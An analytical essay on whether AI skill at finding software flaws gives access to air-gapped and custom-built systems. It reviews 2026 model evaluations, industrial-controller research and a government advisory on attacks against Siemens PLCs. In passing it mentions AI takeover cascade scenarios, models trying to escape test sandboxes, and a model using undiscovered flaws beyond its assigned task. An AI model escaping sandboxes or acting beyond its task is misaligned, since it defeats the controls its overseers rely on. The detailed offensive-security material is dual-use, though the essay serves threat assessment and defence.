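# Does superhuman skill at finding software flaws give access to isolated and custom-built systems?

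## Finding a flaw, having access to it, and causing an effect

A cyberattack is a deliberate action to alter, disrupt or destroy a computer system, or the information and programs in it. Most attacks depend on a weakness in the target, and until recently finding new weaknesses was slow work for a fairly small number of specialists. AI systems now find more of them, and faster. ISACA's *Taking the Myth Out of Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to attack.

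Some people extrapolate from results like that to the claim that an AI system can enter any computer, including one with no outside connection or one built for a single purpose. They reason that the system finds flaws better than any human and that all complex software has flaws. Cascade scenarios, in which an AI seizes power grids, satellites and weapons at about the same time, depend on some version of this argument.

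Both starting points may be true, and the conclusion still does not follow from them. They establish that a flaw is there and that the AI would recognise it given the chance to look. Getting from that to control of the machine, and to some result in the world, takes at least five more premises:

1. Knowledge: the AI can learn enough about the target to know which flaws it has.
2. Access: it can get input to the target and act on it.
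3. Delivery: it has a route by which its code or commands arrive.
4. No trial: the attack works the first time, without a rehearsal on the target.
5. Effect: once the code runs, it produces the result the attacker intended.

Any of these can fail while the original two claims stay true.

### What an attack needs

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone could use to make it do what its owner does not intend. *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (National Research Council, 2007) describes the harm as a loss of confidentiality (secrets get out), integrity (results stop being accurate) or availability (the rightful user cannot use the system). A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so called because they have known of it for zero days. An exploit is input or code that uses a vulnerability. The payload is the part of an attack that, once the exploit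 has worked, produces the intended effect, such as erasing files or changing the speed of a motor.

A successful cyberattack needs a vulnerability, access to that vulnerability, and a payload. This breakdown comes from *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, a chapter of the 2009 US National Research Council report *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics Regarding U.S. Acquisition and Use of Cyberattack Capabilities*, edited by Owens, Dam and Lin. Spying on a computer has the same requirements and differs only in the payload. The committee compared the target to a filing cabinet. The vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick, access is a path to the cabinet, and the payload is whatever the intruder then does to the papers. The lock is equally easy to pick whether the cabinet is in a Washington office or on the International Space Station, but the cabinet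 on the station is much harder to reach, and being better at picking locks does not make it easier to reach.

Access can be remote or close. With remote access, the attacker works from a distance, usually over the internet but sometimes through a modem or a wireless network. With close access, someone near the target installs hardware or software in it. That person may be an agent, a vendor, or anyone in the supply chain who handles the system before it reaches its owner. The two kinds can overlap, as when someone plants hostile code in an update that a software maker then sends out online. Access can also change over time. For example, a submarine's administrative network has no internet connection at sea but may have one in port.

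The committee's standard example of an easy target was a public website, which runs generic software and faces the internet. Its hard case was the electronics aboard a fighter aircraft, which have no internet connection and probably do not run a commercial operating system. An attacker would need close access and very likely a stolen copy of the software. The committee said that even national intelligence agencies, with their money, patience and power over vendors, do not have "magic technologies" for beaming a virus into a computer that lacks outside connections, though it had no specific information about actual American capabilities. This claim is strong because it rests on physics, but it does not rule out subverting a person, which the committee thought was often quicker and cheaper than breaking through a firewall.

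The 2009 analysis treats delivery as part of access. Separating the two is useful because code can reach a machine with which the attacker has no continuing contact, for instance through a technician's laptop that is connected once a year. If a communications channel exists, according to the National Academies chapter, the first payload may only survey the system and fetch something better suited to it. Without a channel, the payload must already suit the target when it arrives, so knowing the target beforehand matters much more. The committee's long list of facts an attacker might want includes the processor model, the history of security patches, and even the name of the shipping company that brings the parts. An attacker without enough of these facts can launch only a broad and blunt attack.

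Martin Libicki went further the same year in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, a study for the US Air Force from the policy institute RAND. He wrote that there is "no forced entry in cyberspace", because anyone who gets in uses a pathway the system provides. He added, admitting to a modest exaggeration, that organisations are vulnerable only to the extent they want to be. TaoSecurity's *Review of Martin Libicki's Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), written by a security practitioner, lists this passage first among five key flaws in the book and attributes it to Libicki's lack of operational experience. The second half of Libicki's claim does look wrong, because owners do not choose flaws they don't know about, and an AI that finds hidden flaws widens the gap between the system they think they run and the one they have. The objection doesn't refute the first half, because an intruder needs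 a pathway whether or not the owner knows about it.

Gaining access to a system is also different from damaging it. In a letter to US intelligence officials, the National Research Council (2010) distinguished the sophistication of an intrusion, which gets an adversary past good defences, from the harm, which depends on what the adversary does afterwards. Attackers usually want to cause harm outside the computer. For example, an attack on the computer that runs a generator could make the generator overheat and destroy itself, and reloading the software would not repair it. Such effects are difficult to plan. Libicki argued in the RAND study that an attacker can understand a target's architecture and test the attack software but still not know how the target will respond, because some undiscovered process may override the fault or alert a human operator.

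### Office computers and industrial ones

Information technology (IT) means the computers that handle an organisation's documents, messages and accounts. Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, lists industrial control, building automation and transport systems as examples of OT. A common component is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machinery. On an assembly line, a PLC repeatedly compares sensor readings with a set value and corrects the machine, with little human involvement.

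OT used to be unfamiliar to outsiders because it ran in isolation, on special hardware with proprietary protocols. According to NIST, that has changed as plants adopted ordinary computers, operating systems and network protocols, and as managers wanted remote access and live data from the factory floor. Fixing flaws is still slow because many processes run continuously, and operators often have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. The Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* describes OT systems that run unchanged for decades. OT therefore accumulates known flaws, and its owners rely heavily on keeping outsiders from accessing it.

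### Segregated and bespoke are different properties

People who doubt that an AI could attack a missile or a power station tend to give two reasons together, that the system is cut off and that it is unlike anything else. A system can have either property without the other. A segregated system is one that its owner has deliberately separated from other networks by filtering, one-way links or physical disconnection. An air gap is the extreme case, in which the system has no network connection to less trusted networks. A bespoke system has software, hardware or a configuration that is unique or nearly so, with no copy that an outsider can easily get.

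| | Standard | Bespoke |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | An office web server | A custom online trading system |
| Segregated | A standard PLC behind an air gap | A weapon's guidance computer |

Segregation makes it harder to reach a system and deliver an attack, but it doesn't hide the flaws in a standard PLC, because anyone can buy the same model and study it for as long as they like. The trading system is custom-built and accepts outside messages all day. Attackers have no copy to take apart, so they must learn how it works by sending it messages while its owners watch the traffic. The guidance computer is both isolated and custom-built, so an attacker who overcomes one protection still faces the other, while the office web server has neither protection.

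Skill at finding flaws is therefore most useful in the top left cell. It also has some value against bespoke systems, which are no less likely to contain mistakes than others. The National Academies committee observed that even custom systems have "nice-to-have" features, and each one could contain a vulnerability. Military buyers also face the same cost pressures as everyone else, so they may build special-purpose systems on a commercial operating system with known flaws.

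### A flaw in a pump controller

An imaginary water plant has a pump controller, a PLC of a kind that thousands of other plants also use. The maker has published a notice about a flaw that lets anyone who can send the controller a certain message change the pump's speed without a password. The plant has not installed the fix, because that would mean stopping the pump. The controller's only connection is a cable to one operator's screen in the same building, so nobody outside the plant can send it anything.

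An AI outside the plant does not need to find a flaw in the controller, because the maker has already described one. The AI's operators could also buy the same controller to practise on. The AI still cannot change the pump's speed, and finding nine more flaws would not help.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate flaws, separates these matters by recording where an attacker has to be. CERT/CC's *Attack Vector* defines several values, including "network" for a flaw that an attacker can use from a distance, "adjacent network" for one that requires a place on the same local network, and "local" for one that requires physical access or an account on the machine. The pump flaw could well score as "network", since the controller takes messages over a network. But the score describes the product, and whether an outsider can reach this particular controller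 depends on the plant's wiring.

Now suppose that the cable runs on to the office network through a firewall, a device that filters traffic. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) recommends keeping industrial controls that owners cannot patch behind a restrictive and constantly updated firewall. The advice is sound, because a barrier also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. But a firewall itself runs software. An AI that can reach the firewall and finds a flaw in it has used its skill at finding flaws to gain access to the pump. The first version of the plant had no such software to attack, so the remaining ways in were physical or human.

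Even if a message arrived, it might have little effect. The operator might notice the change and run the pump by hand, or an independent safety system might shut the pump down.

### Three meanings of "implies"

In the strict logical sense, skill at finding flaws does not imply access to a target. The pump controller is a counterexample, because an attacker could know its flaw perfectly and still have no access to it. Being more intelligent would not help the attacker without some other way in, and finding one would require abilities other than skill at finding flaws.

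A more modest reading is that such skill makes access likely, which is an empirical claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of finding a usable flaw in a target and an independent 2% chance of having a route to it. The chance of having both is 1%. Perfect skill at finding flaws would raise the first chance to 100% and the chance of having both to only 2%. In general, the chance that every step succeeds cannot exceed the chance of the least likely step. But the two chances may not be independent, because the same skill may also open routes, as it did with the plant's firewall. How far it can open them depends on what separates the target from the outside.

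Likelihood also depends on whether the attacker needs a particular target. The National Academies committee thought it "would not be entirely surprising" to find important systems connected to the internet through carelessness or thrift, but added that no attacker can count on "such dumb mistakes" for any particular target. Searching for a careless owner can work for a criminal who will take any victim, but not for someone who needs to reach one specific missile battery, or every power station in a country at the same time.

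The third reading is that skill at finding flaws makes access easier where a route already exists. *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, from the security-testing firm TrustedSec, defends a version of this ("noclip" is a video-game cheat that lets players walk through walls). It argues that AI changes the economics of attack but not the requirements, so a better prompt can't give a machine a route to another part of the network if none exists. Recorded intrusions fit this reading. MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* lists one in which an attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code to break into a server at Mexico's tax authority that was already exposed to the internet. But the MITRE page only collects break-ins of that type, so it doesn't show how AI performs against harder targets.

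Making attacks more expensive protects an owner less than it may seem to. Few organisations have a single, unbroken barrier. TrustedSec describes the usual defence as fifteen years of overlapping products, exceptions and half-finished deployments, with gaps between controls. Most attempts to get through will still fail, but an attacker who can retry at almost no cost can keep trying after many failures.

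## What AI systems have found, and what they were given to find it

The best-known discoveries of 2026 came from attempts that were easy to repeat. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. It also described what the researchers had given the model to work with. An outside attacker targeting an isolated or custom-built system would have to get the same things without the owner's help.

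### Searching inside a container

The researchers set up a container, an environment on a computer with no connection to the internet or other systems. Inside it they placed the program under test and its source code, the text that programmers write and a compiler turns into machine instructions. The model worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model read files and run commands, and the researchers essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. It read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. It repeated this until it either reported that there was no flaw or wrote up a flaw with a demonstration.

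The model first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw. Many copies of the model then worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the highest-ranked. Another copy read their reports and filtered out the trivial ones. Most of the published flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside its allotted space. The team favoured these partly because an existing tool detects them reliably, so the model could check whether a flaw was real.

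About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen others. The successful run cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues pointed out, nobody could have picked it beforehand. The flaw, the most serious that the runs found, lets an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections, but not take control of it. A run cost less than $20 on average, and a failed one had no other consequence because it took place on a copy that nobody depended on. A failed attempt on a live system can crash the machine or leave a trace in its logs.

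A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, was more serious. After several hours of searching, and with no human help beyond the first request, the model produced an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of a server running a common file-sharing service. The exploit needed some facts about the particular server, and the model worked out that many such servers would send most of them to anyone who requested them. An attacker can therefore get some of the missing information from the target machine itself if it responds to outsiders.

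### From a flaw to a working exploit

Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate skills. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this skill was also what had concerned Anthropic most in its internal tests.

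Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox web browser that runs the code in web pages, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more. These exploits ran against a test version that imitates one Firefox process and lacks the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. The experiment therefore measured how well the model can exploit known flaws with one of the main defences missing. The team did get past sandboxes elsewhere. In one case, people working with the model chained several flaws into a web page that could write to the core of a visitor's operating system.

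Single attempts still rarely succeeded in the broadest test. Anthropic ran the model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects, and it gained full control of ten fully patched targets, or about one per 700 runs. The two previous models did not gain full control of any targets.

Mythos Preview could not exploit every flaw it found. It found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did much better when it could start from an ordinary user's account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases it chained two to four flaws to give that user administrator access. It also found a flaw in the software that separates cloud customers' virtual computers, but could not build a working exploit for it. Later models have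 gone further than these April results, but the results show that even someone with the source code, a running copy and thousands of attempts can find a flaw and be unable to exploit it.

In another experiment relevant to custom-built systems, the team gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model picked 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One exploit took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. Carlini and colleagues noted that such exploits often depend on the exact system, and that recompiling Linux with different settings would probably break them "for boring reasons". An attacker with a copy of the altered system might need another day to adapt the exploit, while one who has never seen it would have to guess at the differences.

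### Working from the compiled program

Commercial software usually comes without its source code. This now gives much less protection than it used to, though owners sometimes count on it. In Anthropic's tests on closed-source products, Mythos Preview first reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled program. The researchers then gave it both the reconstruction and the original program, told it to check suspected flaws against the original, and ran the search many times as before. It found ways to crash servers remotely, take over smartphones through flaws in their built-in software, and gain administrator rights on desktop computers.

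Later models are even better at reading compiled programs. SRE-Bench tests this skill. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved 88.0% of the benchmark's tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%, according to noze's article *GPT-6 Astra*.

A capable model no longer needs a program's source code to find flaws in it, but it does need the program itself. Anthropic did all its closed-source work offline, on software it already had.

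### Ten thousand findings, and how many of them people have checked

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that make or maintain widely used software, rather than to the public, so that these organisations could repair their products before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that these partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two grades. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

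The partners were searching their own software, so they did not have to break in or work out what the target was, and nobody was trying to stop them. The total is strong evidence that important software is full of serious flaws and that a model can find them with the owner's cooperation, but it is not evidence that the model could have found them from outside.

For open-source software, Anthropic ran the search itself, on more than 1,000 projects, and published a more detailed count. The model estimated that it had found 23,019 flaws of all grades. For the top two grades, the figures were:

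| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, which is a very good rate for automated reports. The model overrated the severity of some, since only 62% of those checked kept their high or critical grade. Its grades had looked more accurate in a smaller check in April, when reviewers agreed exactly with the model's grade in 89% of 198 reports. The 530 reported flaws include some that nobody had checked yet, because some maintainers asked for unchecked reports.

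Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the company's totals for all grades on the same date. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and only 97, or about 6%, had been patched. Anthropic said this was partly because the normal 90-day period for repairs had only just begun and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it also admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

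The programmer pancake, who maintains radare2, a free toolkit for taking compiled programs apart, was impressed by Anthropic's scanning service. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), pancake describes receiving 372 reports from it in one batch, none of which looked like a false alarm. The service had the full source code, built the program itself with error-detecting tools switched on, and ran it to verify each flaw. Earlier in the year, pancake had used OpenAI's rival service and fixed everything it found, so one thorough AI search had evidently not found every flaw.

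### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI grades its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which sets out what safeguards the company must have before it develops or releases a dangerous model. The top grade for cybersecurity is "Critical". On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that grade for Astra, then an unreleased model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the grade, which no model had received before.

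A model reaches the threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

1. Without human intervention, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and it can do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
2. Starting from nothing more than a "high level desired goal", it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

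"Hardened" means that the owner has configured the system with extra defences. The difference between the two conditions matters a great deal for isolated targets. A model could meet the first by writing exploits in a laboratory, but to meet the second it would have to carry out a whole attack, including getting access. Either condition is enough for the grade, so the grade alone does not show that a model can get access to a target.

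OpenAI's published evidence and its summary of the finding both concern the first condition. OpenAI's summary is that "with the right tools and access" Astra can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems. Access in that summary is something the model starts with.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent serious flaws, made public between June and August, in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. noze reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this newer set, against 11.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. While working on these flaws, Astra also discovered two previously unknown ones (zero-days) and used them in an exploit, although its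 task was only to exploit the flaws supplied.

These scores come from a version of Astra without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. That is the right version to test for a cascade scenario, because the AI in such a scenario is not held back by its maker's filters.

### What opening a file assumes

OpenAI's other evidence comes from assessments led by human experts. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and linked them into a chain that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. The chain started when the browser opened an HTML file, the format used for web pages. Astra also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

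A person or program must open the file before the first chain can do anything. This is hardly an obstacle on an office computer, because people load dozens of web pages a day and click on links from colleagues. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to study fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000 in computing costs, the model produced an exploit that lets an attacker read any file on a victim's computer. The victim only has to load a web page.

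On a segregated system, meeting the same condition is most of the difficulty. A controller that runs a pump has no browser. An engineer's workstation in the same plant may have one, but if it isn't connected to the internet, somebody has to bring the file to it, and the attacker has to know which browser and version it runs. The chain also gives the attacker control only of the computer that opened the file, and the real target may be several machines further on. OpenAI's test was not designed to measure any of this. The operating-system result has a similar gap, since it starts from a user account on the target and does not show how an outsider would get one.

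### The models released since

Progress on exploit writing after April looks steadier than the first jump. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, its system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks) placed the model far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at skills such as exploit development but only modestly above Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cybersecurity tests. It released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model finds vulnerabilities better than its predecessor and tries less often to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Everyone else gets Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic,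 2026) describes as the same underlying model with safeguards added.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also introduced a model trained specifically to find exploitable flaws and confirm that they are real, and the company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes evaluations for judging Critical cybersecurity capability. A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute is more informative about access. The institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra against a simulated company network with no intentionally planted way in.

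### Mass-market software no longer stops a capable model

Despite all these conditions, the discoveries matter outside the laboratory. OpenBSD, Linux and the major browsers are among the most closely examined programs in the world, and their makers have spent decades adding defences. Mythos Preview and Astra got through many of those defences, sometimes for the price of a laptop. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Owners who rely on a widely sold product being too much trouble to study should assume that this no longer protects them.

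Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from defences that block it. They expect the first type to weaken and the second to keep its value, because models get through tedious work quickly. The line between the two is not always clear, however. One of their examples of a hard barrier is loading the core of an operating system at an unpredictable place in memory, yet their post describes the model getting past it by using a second flaw to locate the core.

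This also matters for segregated systems, because firewalls like the one in the imaginary water plant are often mass-market products. Many of them run OpenBSD, though the 27-year-old flaw would only crash such a firewall, which would probably cut the connection rather than open it. Palo Alto Networks, a large firewall maker and one of the companies in Anthropic's update, put more than five times the usual number of patches into its latest release. Mythos Preview also built an exploit for wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that would let an attacker forge the certificates that computers use to identify one another. A forged certificate helps with delivery because the victim's machine would trust the attacker's.

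In each case below, the model could practise without risk, so none tests whether an attack would work the first time on a system the attacker had never handled. None involved physical equipment.

| Result | What the model had | Premise left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: OpenBSD crash | Source code, a running copy, about 1,000 runs | Access to a particular machine; any effect beyond a crash |
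| Mythos Preview: FreeBSD takeover | Source code, a running copy, several hours | Access, if the server does not answer outsiders |
| Mythos Preview: 181 Firefox exploits | Known flaws, a test version with no sandbox, repeated attempts | Delivery to a user; getting past the missing defences |
| Mythos Preview: flaws in closed-source products | The compiled program, offline | Knowledge, if the attacker cannot get the program |
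| Glasswing partners: over 10,000 findings | The owners' own software and their cooperation | Knowledge and access without the owner's help |
| Astra: exploits for recent V8 flaws | 20 known flaws in an engine with public source code | Access and delivery |
| Astra: browser chain | A browser to study, with experts leading the assessment | Delivery, since someone must open the file |
| Astra: full control of an operating system | An ordinary user's account on the machine | Access, since an outsider has no account |
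| GLM 5.3: Firefox exploits | Published fixes that had not yet reached users | Delivery, since someone must load the page |

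## Looking for flaws in software that cannot be obtained

Mythos Preview and Astra searched programs they had been given. An attacker looking for flaws in a custom-built system must first get a copy or find a way to work without one. How hard that is depends on how much of the system an outsider can examine, which varies from one bespoke system to another.

### The ladder of obtainability

The table arranges targets as a ladder, with the hardest to obtain at the top. Many military systems belong near the top.

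| Target | What an outsider can examine | What skill at finding flaws can do |
|---|---|---|
| A one-off system with a classified or unpublished design | Scattered documents, and perhaps parts that other products share | Suggest likely mistakes, with no way to check them |
| A device sold only to vetted customers | Manuals and brochures, or a leaked or second-hand unit | Little without a unit, and a great deal with one |
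| A device anyone can buy | The hardware and the software inside it | Find flaws and test exploits on a real unit, though not with the owner's own settings |
| A compiled program anyone can download | The program, without its source code | Find flaws nearly as well as with source code, and test exploits if the program can run outside its usual hardware |
| A program with public source code | Everything except how a particular owner has set it up | Find flaws and test exploits at will |

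How hard a piece of software is to obtain depends on the easiest copy to get. For example, Wind River makes VxWorks, an operating system in more than 2 billion industrial, medical and other devices, and supplies the source code to companies that buy a licence. Outsiders can ask the sales team for an evaluation version, but Seri, Vishnepolsky and Zusman (2019), in *Critical vulnerabilities to remotely compromise VxWorks, the most popular RTOS*, thought this route was probably useless to security researchers. They didn't need it, because many products that run VxWorks are on open sale and their makers usually put the firmware (the software built into a device) online. That firmware often still contains the names the programmers gave to its parts, which makes it much easier to turn back into readable code.

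Devices on open sale take more work, but not a prohibitive amount. For *OT ICEFALL*, a 2022 study of industrial equipment, researchers at the security company Forescout bought popular devices, set them up in a laboratory, recorded their network traffic and took their software apart. They timed this work across 17 product families. Understanding one simple proprietary protocol, the manufacturer's own rules for how a device exchanges commands, took between a day and two weeks of one person's time. Complex systems with several protocols took five to six months. Unusual processors and in-house operating systems can slow the work because standard tools do not support them, but almost none of the firmware was encrypted or deliberately scrambled.

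Those are human timings from 2022, and models that solve nearly all of SRE-Bench should be much faster. But a better model doesn't make the device easier to buy, and with a one-off system it has very little to work on. It can guess that a program that accepts files will mishandle a malformed one, and may well be right, but it can't check without a copy to run.

### How a target moves down the ladder

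The most direct way to get such software is to steal it. IOActive's *Iranian-Affiliated Actors Expand PLC Targeting to Siemens and Schneider Electric* (July 2026) described intruders who used the controller makers' own engineering software to steal project files from their victims. A project file holds the program that a plant's engineers wrote for a controller, along with its settings. The controllers were standard products, so the stolen files were the custom-built part. The controllers were also exposed to the internet, so the intruders already had access and used it to gain knowledge. If the target had been isolated, they would have had to steal the files from somewhere else, such as a contractor's office.

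A leaked copy stays useful for a long time. According to Seri and colleagues, a researcher with the source code for any one version of VxWorks' network software since version 6.5 could combine it with downloaded firmware to reconstruct any other version to nearly the quality of source code. Replacing a leaked version with a newer one therefore doesn't fully restore secrecy.

Published documents are more useful for choosing where to look for flaws than for finding them, because they describe what the designers meant the system to do, and most vulnerabilities are departures from that. A procurement notice may name the supplier and the model, a patent may explain how a mechanism works, and a manual may list every command. Forescout used product documentation, datasheets and marketing material to learn where the devices it studied were installed.

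Industrial equipment is a partial exception, because many of its weaknesses are part of the design. Nine of Forescout's findings concerned protocols that never check who is sending a command, so an attacker might need little more than a list of the commands for those devices. But documents can also mislead. *Concluding OT:ICEFALL* (Wetzels and Hassanien, 2023) describes products that check the password only in the operator's software, so anyone who contacts the underlying service directly can bypass it. A brochure would list the password as a feature, and an attacker would have to examine the product to discover the bypass.

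### Bespoke systems contain shared parts

Few custom-built systems are entirely custom, since their builders often buy the operating system and the network software. An attacker can then look for flaws in a copy of the same component from an ordinary product, without seeing the rest of the target. This is the best argument that skill at finding flaws extends to systems no outsider can obtain, and three families of flaws show how far that argument holds.

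URGENT/11 is a set of 11 flaws that Seri and colleagues at the security firm Armis found in IPnet, the network software in VxWorks. Six of them could let an attacker run code on a device from elsewhere on the network. Three of the flaws were already in IPnet when Wind River acquired it in 2006. SecurityWeek's *Urgent/11 Flaws Impact More RTOS Used by Medical, Industrial Devices* reports that other operating systems had the same problem. Armis later counted more than 30 security notices from companies whose products were affected. One concerned a hospital patient monitor running a version of VxWorks that was 12 years old.

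Ripple20, a set of 19 flaws in a network library from the company Treck, spread in a similar way. Kol and Oberman (2020) announced the flaws in *CVE-2020-11896 RCE CVE-2020-11898 Info Leak* and estimated that hundreds of millions of devices contained them. The makers of those devices ranged from one-person workshops to multinational corporations. Forescout found signs of the library in more than 90,000 devices on networks it monitors, including infusion pumps, printers and industrial control equipment.

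An exploit written for one device may not work on others with the same flaw. Kol and Oberman demonstrated theirs on a small network module that other manufacturers build into their products, and they expected the same techniques to work on anything containing that module or its close relatives. However, Finite State's *The Aftershock of Ripple20* concludes that no exploit could work on every device containing Treck's library, and that attackers would find tailoring one to each device too costly. The company, which sells tools for analysing firmware, identified 20 devices containing the library and found that most of those it tested were not vulnerable to the two worst flaws. Treck supplies the library as source code, and each maker chooses which parts to include and which options to switch on. Nearly all had switched on an error check that blocked one flaw, and the other was absent wherever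 the maker had left out the function concerned. For the second flaw, Finite State had to build a different malicious message for an HP device than for the module.

Finite State had a commercial interest in device-by-device testing, but the differences it found are concrete, and they match Carlini and colleagues' remark that recompiling Linux with other settings would probably break an exploit. Its argument about cost is now weaker. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that an AI adapted an exploit for one of the NUCLEUS:13 flaws in the Nucleus operating system to work on a second model of WAGO controller. This cost $536, though the AI had a lot of human help and the live controller to test on.

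Even when adaptation takes less work, an attacker still has to learn which shared component a target contains, which version, and with which options. Even the makers' customers often don't know this. Forescout traced the component ProConOS, which runs the control program inside a PLC, to products from 13 manufacturers, but two of the public records of its flaws named only one of them. Some manufacturers rename or modify ProConOS, and others replace its protocols with their own, so a product can contain the component without having all its flaws.

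Critical systems may also use a different edition of a shared component from the one in ordinary products. CERT NZ's *'Urgent 11' vulnerabilities in VxWorks operating systems* lists the certified editions of VxWorks among those that the URGENT/11 flaws did not affect. An attacker who found those flaws in a printer could not have used them against a system running a certified edition.

### Studying a system by sending it messages

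An attacker can sometimes look for flaws in software without having a copy of it. If a system answers messages, each reply reveals something about it. The attacker can work out what software the system probably runs, send it unusual requests, and infer from the errors how it handles them. Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit got the information it was missing this way. An AI can also keep probing for much longer than a person would.

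This method needs a connection, so it does not work on a guidance computer behind an air gap. The target must also tolerate crashes, because the attacker searches for memory errors by triggering them. When a remote machine crashes, the attacker has no tool to record where the fault occurred and sees only that the replies have stopped.

Industrial controllers tolerate repeated probing badly. According to Rapid7 (2023), a plant manager's usual objection to even a routine scan is that the controllers "fall over" and that minutes of downtime cost millions. Rapid7 had just published a guide to scanning one common family of controllers safely, so careful scanning need not crash them. But a scan that avoids dangerous inputs also avoids many of the inputs that would expose a flaw. Wetzels and Hassanien found two flaws in WAGO controllers that crash the device and leave it down until someone restarts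 it by hand. If a search took 100,000 messages and one in a thousand caused such a crash (invented numbers), a technician would have to restart the controller a hundred times, and somebody would probably investigate long before the search finished.

An online service is much easier to study this way, because it may restart within seconds and handle so much traffic that a few odd requests go unnoticed. An attacker can also find some flaws without causing a crash. For example, a single message can show that a controller obeys commands sent without a password.

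### The Siemens warnings of August 2026

Attackers are already using AI against controllers they can reach. The joint US government advisory *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes preparations for attacks on American installations in sectors including water, energy, chemicals and food.

The attackers had AI write scripts from public information about the controllers. The scripts use an open-source library that communicates in the controllers' own protocol, and they can read and change a controller's memory, settings and control program. The attackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. They targeted the S7-200, S7-300, S7-400, S7-1200 and S7-1500 series, including the safety versions of the S7-1500, which are meant to keep a process from becoming dangerous.

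All of these are standard products with known flaws, and the attackers did not need to break through any isolation. They used internet scanning services to find controllers that were exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks. Some ran outdated software, and some still had default passwords or very weak protection. The agencies therefore advise owners to install the patches, strengthen access controls and make sure that nobody can reach the controllers from the internet. They judge that AI has "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time that such scripts require, but the attackers' access came from weaknesses in the owners' own networks.

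The agencies think the attackers were probably exploring and preparing for later disruption. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, likewise describes mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The intruders in the July campaign that IOActive described had gone further, changing the control program at one American victim to disable safety shutdowns and alarms.

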